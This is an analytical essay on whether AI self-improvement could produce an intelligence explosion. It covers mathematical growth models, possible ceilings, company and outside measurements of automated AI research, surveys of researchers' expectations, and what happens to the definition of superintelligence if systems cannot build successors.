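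Ord uses two extreme cases to show that doing very well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. In the first, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2^A. Starting from 1, *A* rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then, after about two years, to a number with 620 digits. This growth is not singular, because the generation times shrink too slowly. In the second, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. This growth is singular, but *A* does not become infinite for about 100 years, and after 90 years it has risen by only about 225. The first case would be far more alarming to anyone worried about rapid change, even though it is not singular.

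### Solomonoff's doublings

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) describes an early model of a self-improvement loop in which each generation takes less time than the last. In Ord's simplified version, AI researchers run on the computers they are speeding up, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. If this pattern continued without limit, infinitely many doublings would take a total of four years.

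Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to build and install the new machines.

| Doubling | Months it takes with no minimum | Month it finishes | Months it takes with a three-month minimum | Month it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| 3 | 6 | 42 | 6 | 42 |
| 4 | 3 | 45 | 3 | 45 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 46.5 | 3 | 48 |
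| 6 | 0.75 | 47.3 | 3 | 51 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 47.8 | 3 | 57 |

If the doubling time can't fall below three months, it stops shrinking after the fourth doubling. Speed then doubles four times a year, a 16-fold annual increase. Computers are 512 times their starting speed after five years and 8,192 times after six. At the original rate of one doubling every two years, they would be eight times as fast after six years.

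Growth is steady in this example because each generation exactly doubles speed. If successive three-month generations multiplied speed by 2, 4 and 16, growth would keep accelerating, but speed could never become infinite in a finite time. For this reason, Ord warns against confusing generation time with doubling time, which can fall towards zero while each generation still takes three months. If each generation instead added a fixed amount of speed, growth would be linear.

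Growth can become infinite in a finite time even if the doublings do not halve in length. Moravec found that this happens if the speed of each generation of machines rises as the square of its number. If the first generation takes two years and speeds rise as 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the second generation takes six months, the third takes less than three, and infinitely many generations take about 3.3 years in total. If speeds rose only as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the total time would be infinite.

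Solomonoff's own model was more complicated. He assumed that human computer scientists halve the cost of computing every four years, and that a steady budget buys machines that join them in the work. His equations reach infinity after about 5 years if each year's budget would buy, at the starting price, as much computing power as the whole human field has, or after about 11 years if it would buy a tenth as much. Solomonoff remarked that infinities like this usually mean the equations have broken down. He thought the weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, because past improvements had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor. He still thought 100-fold growth within the 11 years was very likely.

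### How short could a generation be?

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Different parts of AI development take very different amounts of time. An AI system can rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, developers need months to design a better way to train models, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades.

The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. An agent that repeatedly rewrites the software around its model may find some useful changes, but it will probably run out of them unless someone also improves the model. AI systems could speed up training, which would shorten a slower and more important loop, but Eth and Davidson do not suggest that this could continue indefinitely. Since full training runs can take three months or more, it seems plausible that each round of this loop would take at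 least a few weeks or months, unless AI systems can keep making large improvements to existing models.

One advantage of generation time is that companies can measure it directly. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report it, especially for the main training run and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

### Possible ceilings

Besides a minimum generation time, which limits how fast AI can improve, there may be a ceiling on how intelligent it can become. The computer scientist Toby Walsh thinks an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists a fundamental upper bound on intelligence among his reasons. But a ceiling prevents an explosion only if it is close to the starting point. Ord describes six possible ceilings, some of which could be much lower than others.

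Intelligence itself may have a limit. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world and would still lose a game if its opponent started with a large enough advantage. It also could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. For example, if small errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements 1,000 times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

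Resources could impose a lower ceiling. The Solar System has only one of our galaxy's about 200 billion stars, so a superintelligence that needed the resources of many stars to become more intelligent would have to wait a long time to reach them.

The technology in use could impose an even lower limit. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than some other kind of program running on the same chips. A superintelligence might get past these limits by inventing a different technology. But a new kind of chip might need new factories, so the explosion could slow to the pace of construction long before it reached any physical limit.

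Limited training data could leave a system highly intelligent but unable to learn certain skills, particularly those people find hard to put into words. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how optimists think AI could solve this problem. In their scenario, AI systems take only months to develop an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do, and AI can transform the world less than a year after automating its own improvement. But such an algorithm would probably require a new approach, and nobody can predict when someone will find one.

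Finally, improvement may stall early because of some weakness in the AI that began it. For example, the systems might become too large and complicated to improve further. Two explosions that started with different AI systems might therefore end at different levels of intelligence, and one might stop before reaching superintelligence.

In the equations, a ceiling appears as an extra term that is small at first and later cancels the growth. A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* claimed that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, but this is true only if the resistance grows faster than the feedback. With dA/dt = A² − A, growth is still singular from any starting point above 1. With dA/dt = A² − A³/K, growth almost follows A² while *A* is small, then levels off at *K*. If *K* is a million times the starting value, dA/dt = A² would describe most of the climb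 well, though it wrongly predicts a singularity at the end.

### From human speed to a plateau

Ord thinks generation times may well stop falling before AI systems stop improving. If each generation multiplies ability by about the same factor, he expects these phases:

1. People do all the research, and ability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the research and generation times fall, so growth is faster than exponential.
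3. Generation times reach their minimum, and ability grows exponentially again at machine speed.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The three-month minimum in Solomonoff's example gives an idea of how long it might take to reach the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is a million times the starting speed, or about 20 doublings away. At one doubling every two years, people would need 40 years to reach it. AI researchers would need 45 months for the first four doublings and 48 months for the other 16, just under eight years in total, plus any time lost as progress slows near the ceiling. If the ceiling is only 100 times the starting speed, the period of three-month doublings lasts less than a year.

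Progress could be dangerously fast even without an intelligence explosion. Ord considers a case in which AI makes AI research ten times as fast, so each year brings a decade's worth of progress. If ability previously doubled every two years, it would now double about every ten weeks and rise 32-fold in a year. That is twice the annual growth in the example with the three-month minimum, and it requires no acceleration after the initial speed-up.

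### Why past growth cannot settle the question

In the table of Solomonoff's doublings, the first 45 months are the same with and without the minimum. Someone who had watched doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months could not tell from that record whether the next would take 3 months or 1.5. The conditions in Ord's theorem apply to every later generation, so no finite set of measurements can show whether a loop meets them.

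Rising growth rates are especially easy to mistake for singular growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. Suppose an AI system's ability rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If the pattern continues, ability will be about 310 times its starting level after a year and about 81 million times after two years. But this growth isn't singular, because ability remains finite at every future date.

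The same problem applies to real evidence of acceleration. *Iron Makes Iron* quotes a METR study which found that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This could be an early stage of an explosion or a single speed-up that leads to no further acceleration.

Ord also suggests looking at whether the feedback loop is getting stronger or weaker as AI systems improve, and at how far generation times can fall. For example, if every important improvement depended on a training step that could never take less than a month, that would rule out singular growth, however quickly AI was improving at the time.

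### Infinite scores without unlimited intelligence

Some measures of ability can become infinite without anything impossible happening. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of ruining a task for each hour the task would take a skilled person. It then has a 50% chance of completing a 69-hour task, so its 50% time horizon is 69 hours. If the hourly chance of failure falls to 0.1%, the time horizon rises to about 693 hours, and if it falls to zero, the time horizon is infinite. The same improvements raise the system's reliability per hour from 99% to 99.9% to 100%.

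Ord compares this to the first mathematical description of a black hole, published in 1916, which contained an infinity at the hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came only from the coordinates they were using. The description also contains an infinity at the centre, which no change of coordinates removes. A time horizon that becomes infinite is like the infinity at the edge, because the infinity disappears when we measure reliability instead.

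A system with an infinite time horizon might still be uncreative, or need far more examples than a person does to learn something new. Another system might complete METR's tasks with much less computing power or solve harder ones. Perfect reliability also would not necessarily bring generation times close to zero, because a time horizon measures how long a task a system can handle, not how fast it works.

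Most models of a software intelligence explosion track efficiency, which has a similar weakness. On problems whose answers a computer cannot check, current training methods might stop producing improvements even with unlimited computing power. AI systems could then remain worse than people at some important intellectual tasks even if efficiency grew toward infinity in a finite time.

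## What do measurements of automated AI research show so far?

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, but a calibration from September 2026 suggests that they do not yet add enough for the research to accelerate itself. Cunningham and colleagues compared how much research effort each improvement in AI models has added with how much it would have to add for "self-sustaining acceleration". By this they mean that AI systems speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. This is nearly the same as a software intelligence explosion, but they reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for singular growth.

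### How much each improvement has to add

Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product has to be above 1:

- the returns to research, *r*
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1%
- the percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%

They measure capabilities with Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. They treat the score as the logarithm of capability, so each extra point multiplies capability by the same factor.

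For the returns to research, they use estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, which makes *r* equal to 1. For the third quantity, they look at how ECI scores rise with training compute. Doubling the compute has raised a model's score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency would do the same. A one-point gain therefore requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient.

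Since *r* is 1, maintaining the same rate of progress after a one-point gain takes 15% more research effort, so progress accelerates only if the gain makes research more than 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by more than 15%.

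### How much each improvement has added

No study has measured how much an extra ECI point adds to research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues worked out a rough average from recent progress at Anthropic. They start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 together with the coding agent Claude Code. At that time nobody had shown conclusively that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential trial found that it made experienced programmers less productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the April 2026 system card for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that its engineers thought Claude made them about four times as productive.

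A fourfold rise over 16 points is an average of about 9% a point. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen about ninefold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. They also point out that labour is only one part of research, so a gain in engineers' productivity increases total research effort by a smaller proportion. Both problems suggest the true figure is below 9%. However, 9% is an average, and they think each new point has probably been adding more than the last. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

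| Change to the calculation | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| AI makes engineers twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Labour has one-third of the weight in research effort, and σ is 1 | 15% | 3% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points | 15% | 19% |
| *r* is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's estimate based on papers | 8% | 9% |
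| Algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three | 7% | 9% |

The last three changes would each put Anthropic above the threshold. The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list in their own paper, and it covers all ways of improving a model, not only the first phase of training. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, given how quickly OpenAI has increased the compute it uses to run coding models, and that would raise the threshold again. The twofold figure is the top of the range from a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

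The calibration gives some reason to doubt that research at Anthropic was already accelerating itself, but it can't rule this out. The paper calls the calculation very rough and reports almost no evidence for the middle quantity in its condition.

They also suggest estimating that quantity from what companies spend. Older research on the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer implies that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI gives the effect on total research effort. If the percentage is 30%, that share would have to be just over half for each point to add 15% to total effort. If it is 15%, even a company that spent its whole research budget on running AI researchers would fall slightly short.

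No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues guess that it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. The 15% to 30% range is also uncertain, because it combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. A company could calculate its own share from its accounts much more easily than it could measure how productive its researchers are.

### Anthropic's automation index

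In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based this figure on internal work records, including Slack messages. It rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without humans.

Anthropic placed more than 90% of its research and development at AL3 or above, and none at AL5. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. To reach AL5, an AI would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all on its own.

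These figures are Anthropic's own. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* calls them the "clearest indication yet" that AI can speed up the development of future models. They are clear evidence of delegation, but they give little evidence of how much faster research has become. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The speedup could be larger if Claude also saves time on the work it shares with people, which the index does not measure.

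AI's share of research tasks can also rise without any existing work getting faster. Suppose a laboratory has 100 research tasks, all led by people. If agents then run 35 extra analyses that people would not have thought worth the effort, AI leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%. The extra analyses may be useful, but the original 100 tasks still take as long as before. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, so some of their work was probably of this kind.

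Comparing research decisions comes closer to measuring skill. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This is also Anthropic's own result, but it bears on whether AI can choose what to do next in addition to carrying out instructions.

### OpenAI's research intern

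OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

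By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than the staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, and not how many researchers the agents could replace. It measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that solves its problem.

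OpenAI's figures on success are more informative. Between January and July, agents generally became more likely to succeed at tasks at several difficulty levels. But in the last six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those tasks failed more often than the rest, the true success rates are lower than the published ones.

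Researchers also gave agents more kinds of work. In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were also monitoring training runs and giving technical help, and one team had stopped holding help sessions for researchers because so few people came. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output.

The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents probably contributed, but OpenAI notes that its supply of compute had also grown significantly. It expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress from speeding up as much as these individual measures.

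A safety measure at OpenAI gave some evidence about which inputs to AI research are scarce. On 7 August, the company restricted work on Astra, its latest model, to more secure research environments. In the following week, researchers used 59% less computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models, but they increased their use of it for other models by enough to offset about 85% of the drop. We would expect this if they had more experiments in mind than they could run, although the replacement experiments may have been less valuable.

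### From busier engineers to faster progress

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This does not show that AI progress is eight times as fast, because engineers write more code when it takes less effort, and much of the added code may be less important than what they would have written anyway.

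It is harder to estimate how much faster progress becomes when staff are more productive. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to help its staff about ten times as much as it currently does to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes and disputes this estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If staff are now four times as productive, Anthropic's estimate implies that they would have to work about 40 times as fast to double the pace. Redwood Research guesses that five times as fast would be enough, and thinks that a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project implies about eight times.

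These estimates also differ in what they imply about the present. The table assumes that each 1% increase in the speed of labour speeds up progress by a fixed percentage.

| Source | Speed of labour needed to double progress | Speed of progress if labour is 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 40 times | 1.3 times |
| AI Futures Project | about 8 times | 1.6 times |
| Redwood Research | about 5 times | 1.8 times |

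In its post, Redwood Research also doubts that the fourfold gain is real. If AI makes staff only 1.5 times as productive, then under Redwood's view of how labour affects progress, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as without AI.

METR found that Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. AI's help with research may explain only part of that increase, because AI companies were also adding staff and chips. To measure AI's contribution, we would need to know how fast Anthropic would have improved its models with the same staff and chips but without Claude.

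### Checks from outside the companies

One experiment compared how much improvement money buys from AI agents and from people. METR gave agents a task based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed. Cunningham and colleagues, some of whom work at METR, report that agents found their first improvements cheaply but had almost stopped finding more after spending a few thousand dollars in a run, while the returns on human labour diminished much more slowly.

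This result suggests that running agents for longer does not yet replace researchers. Agents seem to use up the easy improvements and then get stuck, and a temporary spurt in progress would end the same way. But the agents' results come from a single run on one small problem, and a later model might make much more progress before getting stuck.

Other tests give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues' summary of recent system cards, in which companies describe how their models perform, finds that models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complicated debugging. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They also cite an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop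 at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops can have lower standards than the main conference, and one accepted paper does not show how often the system fails.

The companies' own tests are often too easy for the newest models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's conclusion, in a February 2026 risk report, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Because the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Such a small survey may be enough to show that a model is obviously not ready to replace anyone, but it could easily miss a gradual change.

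*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast automated AI research. Almost all of this evidence depends on what companies choose to publish. The report also warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

### What AI researchers expect

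AI researchers disagree about where automation will lead. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for non-profits.

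The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether that speedup would feed back on itself, which milestones might indicate a rapid acceleration, and what companies and governments should do about the risks. They also asked whether participants expected an intelligence explosion and which parts of the idea they doubted.

Only two of the 25 participants clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement, and 20 thought that automating AI research was one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet participants in 16 interviews expressed doubts about explosive growth, citing technical constraints. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. These answers are consistent, since recursive self-improvement need not accelerate.

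Seventeen participants described a similar path, from systems that help with code to systems that do research more and more independently. Researchers at frontier companies mostly thought small, steady improvements would be enough to get there, while academics more often expected to need new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could come up with a "paradigm shifting" idea, partly because nobody can recognise one in advance. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the difficulty was telling good ones from bad.

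Participants offered several explanations for the split between companies and universities. People inside the companies have seen earlier predictions of failure prove wrong. Believers are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that anyone who talked about an intelligence explosion risked being treated as a crackpot. We can't tell from these explanations which group is right.

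We can't infer from this sample what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. They found ten through personal contacts and recommendations, and most of the others through papers or workshops on related subjects. People who find the topic silly were presumably less likely to accept. One author alone developed the categories for the answers, and Anthropic's Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts.

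The definition participants heard was also ambiguous. In it, each generation of AI builds the next "faster and better than the last time", but the result is exponential growth. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so a participant could agree with one part of the definition but not the other.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) in August 2025 whether the growth of effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is about a different event, since a system could build its successor without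 tripling the pace of progress.

### The case for expecting acceleration

In a September 2026 policy paper, Chan and colleagues argue that acceleration should be taken seriously. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They think preliminary evidence shows that this is possible, but they do not claim that it will happen.

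They extrapolate the recent growth in time horizons and tentatively suggest that by mid-2028, AI systems will be able to complete research projects lasting several months. They expect AI research to be automated before most other jobs because it takes place on computers, it often has clear measures of success, and AI companies understand it better than anyone else.

If AI took over all the research, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would make the automated workforce 100 times as large within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by that much. Chan and colleagues also argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast, so it seems odd to assume that a much larger or faster workforce would make little difference. The comparison is helpful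 but not conclusive, because losing most researchers could slow progress sharply even if other limits kept additional researchers from speeding it up much.

Their main numerical argument is about diminishing returns. They use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging the underlying figures gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

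Chan and colleagues say that this calculation leaves out shortages of compute and data. It also sets λ above 1, its usual maximum, so that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. With the same *r* of about 1.4, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years if λ is 1 and about three if λ is 0.6, though either would still be a radical change.

It is less certain that *r* exceeds 1 than the size of the estimates might suggest. The 90% intervals for two of the three estimates extend well below 1, and the range of estimates leaves out the 0.96 that Ho and Whitfill got from OpenAI's staff and compute. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* could be lower than these estimates if chips are scarce, or higher if better researchers can do things that a larger number of researchers cannot.

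They agree with Cunningham and colleagues that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold, and add that newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Several of the authors also work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, which gives them relevant experience and an interest in how governments respond.

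### Results that would change people's minds

A controlled trial could test the 15% threshold directly. A company with a new model that scores one ECI point higher than its current one could give it to a random half of its research teams, then compare the two groups' progress over the next few months. If the teams with the new model made 25% more progress with the same chips, people who rely on the 9% estimate would have to reconsider. A 3% gain would be hard to reconcile with an imminent intelligence explosion. The company would need a good measure of research progress and enough teams to distinguish a real difference from luck.

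The pace of algorithmic progress is another test. If Claude came to lead 80% of Anthropic's research but the company's algorithms still became only three times as efficient each year, that would be strong evidence that something other than labour was holding research back. If efficiency instead began to grow much faster while staff and chips grew no faster than before, sceptics would have to explain the extra progress. A single year of faster growth could be a spurt, so they could reasonably wait to see whether it continued.

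Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures, including how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. These data would improve estimates of *r* and show whether each ECI point adds more than the last. Figures on running costs would also narrow the uncertainty behind Tadepalli's result that 49% of simulations produced an explosion. Experiments with different compute budgets could help resolve Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates.

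The researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues named more specific milestones. One would be impressed if an AI trained a model with 7 billion weights almost entirely by itself, even if unreliably. Another's milestone was an AI that proposes a new post-training method and shows that it works on a model with about 30 billion weights. A third would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if models became better at judging research ideas in areas they had not been trained on. A researcher at a frontier company suggested watching for time horizons of 40 hours.

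People outside the companies might not learn promptly that an AI had reached one of these milestones. Of the 20 participants who clearly answered the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected companies to release them to the public. Participants cited the advantage over competitors and the shortage of chips as reasons to keep the models internal. If companies do so, the best evidence about whether AI research is accelerating itself will come from systems that only their developers can test.

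## If a superintelligence could not build others, would the definition still matter?

The definition would matter more, because the first superintelligence might then remain the most capable system in the world for years. If it soon built something better, a stricter definition would mostly change when people announced that superintelligence had arrived.

The edge of space raises the same issue. The World Air Sports Federation puts it at 100 kilometres above the Earth, while several American agencies put it at about 80. The choice hardly matters for a rocket on its way to the Moon, which passes both heights in less than a minute. But some tourist flights have turned back between the two heights, so whether their passengers have been to space depends on the definition.

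Suppose that, on some agreed scale, a strict definition of superintelligence requires eight times as much ability as a loose one, a difference of three doublings. If ability doubles every month, the first system to meet the strict definition arrives three months after the first to meet the loose one. If it doubles every ten years, the gap is 30 years. If ability levels off at four times the loose threshold, no system ever meets the strict definition.

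When progress is that slow, anyone who hears that people have built a superintelligence needs to ask which definition the speaker means. A system that outperforms every individual could give each clinic a first-rate diagnostician, while one that outperforms every organisation could also run a drug company.

### What it could do without successors

A superintelligence might fail to build a better one for several reasons, and each would leave it with different abilities.

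| Why it does not build a better system | What it could still do | How long this might last |
|---|---|---|
| It is weak at AI design | Run as many fast copies in medicine, law or mathematics, while people design the next model | Until people build a better AI designer |
| It outperforms individuals but not organisations | Do the hardest individual work, and speed up the staff who build the next model | Until its owners can run enough copies |
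| It lacks chips, energy or data | Solve problems that need more thought than equipment, and look for cheaper ways to run itself | Until supplies grow or it needs less |
| It is already near a ceiling | Work faster and in more copies as chips improve | Until someone finds a way past the ceiling, if there is one |
| It is unwilling, or somebody forbids it | Use all its other abilities, and perhaps design a successor without building it | Until the system or the rule changes |

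Even a design that never improved could do a great deal of work. A person with a full-time job works about 2,000 hours a year. A copy running day and night at ten times human speed would do about 88,000 hours of human work in a year, or as much as a person does in 44 years. Ten thousand copies would do 440,000 years' worth annually. In mathematics, much of this work could lead straight to results, but in medicine a lot of it would have to wait for clinical trials.

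A shortage of chips is different because it limits copies as well as successors. The world might then have only a few superintelligences, and much would depend on which problems their owners gave them.

More chips could also turn a system that outperforms individuals into one that can replace an organisation. In the earlier example, a laboratory had enough compute for 50 copies but needed 100 to match its staff. If the laboratory's supply of chips doubled every seven months, like the world's stock, and it used the same share to run copies, it could run 100 after seven months and 1,600 after about three years. The premise that a superintelligence can build another might therefore be false when the system first appears and true within a year, even if the system did not change.

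If the system is near a ceiling, the definition matters for much longer. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach various levels of ability, defines two relevant levels. A "top-human-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An "artificial superintelligence" must exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

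Suppose the median professional scores 100 on some task and the best human scores 130. An AI needs 130 to meet the first definition and 190 to meet the second. If no AI built with current methods can score above 160, people will have systems that beat every expert but will never have a superintelligence by the second definition. Someone who uses the word for anything better than the best humans will look at the same systems and say that superintelligence arrived long ago.

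A ban on building better superintelligences would be less stable than an inability to build them, because one decision could restart the series. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI can automate from research it has already automated. They count research as automatable once AI can, on its own and at the same cost, improve technology at least as much as human researchers do. Companies might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. A superintelligence that could build a better one but was not allowed to would look from the outside much like one that couldn't, but it would be a serious mistake to confuse the two.

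### Is the label ever useful?

Some people think that only specific capabilities matter, and that nobody needs to decide which systems are superintelligences. A hospital wants to know how often a system misses pneumonia, and a government wants to know whether a system can break into the power grid. Once they know this, the label adds very little.

The label can also mislead people about which systems are dangerous. Because the definition covers virtually all cognitive tasks, a system that was brilliant at hacking but poor at law and medicine would not qualify. A regulation that applied only to superintelligences would not restrict that system, however much damage it could do.

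The definition of superintelligence does not matter for most practical decisions, or for the bootstrapping argument. To find out whether a system can build its successor, we should test it on AI research. We do not need to know whether it can write good poetry or whether it qualifies as a superintelligence.

Nobody can test a general system on everything. People will use it for tasks that no tester thought of, and if it meets a broad definition of superintelligence, they have some reason to expect it to do those well too. A list of tested abilities can also go out of date quickly. One forecasting question counts an AI as superintelligent if it can match the best humans at any task, or learn to do so within seven days. A thorough test of such a system might reveal only a small part of what it could do a week later.

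Some decisions also require a general threshold. If governments agreed to forbid superintelligence, they would have to define it. If progress were slow, a company could operate just below the threshold for decades, so governments would have good reason to argue about its exact position. But if progress were fast, a system just below the threshold might build one far above it within weeks. Moving the threshold slightly would then achieve little, and governments would do better to restrict systems that can automate AI research.

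### Accelerating research without superintelligence

A system could also be excellent at AI research but fall well short of superintelligence, because only the capabilities that Cunningham and colleagues call narrow feed back into research. Algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate regardless of whether the broad capabilities that raise economic output improved.

Broad capabilities accelerate only if they also keep benefiting from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues use "superelasticity" to measure how this benefit changes as algorithms improve. If the superelasticity is −0.3, each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes the next 1% rise about 0.3% less useful for broad capabilities. For broad capabilities to accelerate, the strength of the research loop plus the superelasticity must exceed 1.

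Suppose the research loop has a strength of 1.2, which is enough for algorithmic progress to accelerate, and the superelasticity is −0.3. Their sum is 0.9, so broad capabilities grow more and more slowly. The table compares each quantity with its starting value, assuming that the strength and the superelasticity stay constant.

| Doublings of algorithmic efficiency | Growth rate of efficiency | Benefit to broad capabilities from a 1% gain | Growth rate of broad capabilities |
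|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.5 |

After ten doublings, algorithms are improving four times as fast as at the start, but broad capabilities only half as fast. A company in this position could truthfully report that its AI research was accelerating while its customers noticed less improvement each year.

The numbers are only illustrative, and Cunningham and colleagues call the clean split between narrow and broad capabilities a strong simplification. Methods that make AI better at improving algorithms would probably also make it better at other tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. The researchers think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could solve old mathematical puzzles and produce new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier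 fields remains slow. It could also turn one company's or country's small technical lead into a large one.

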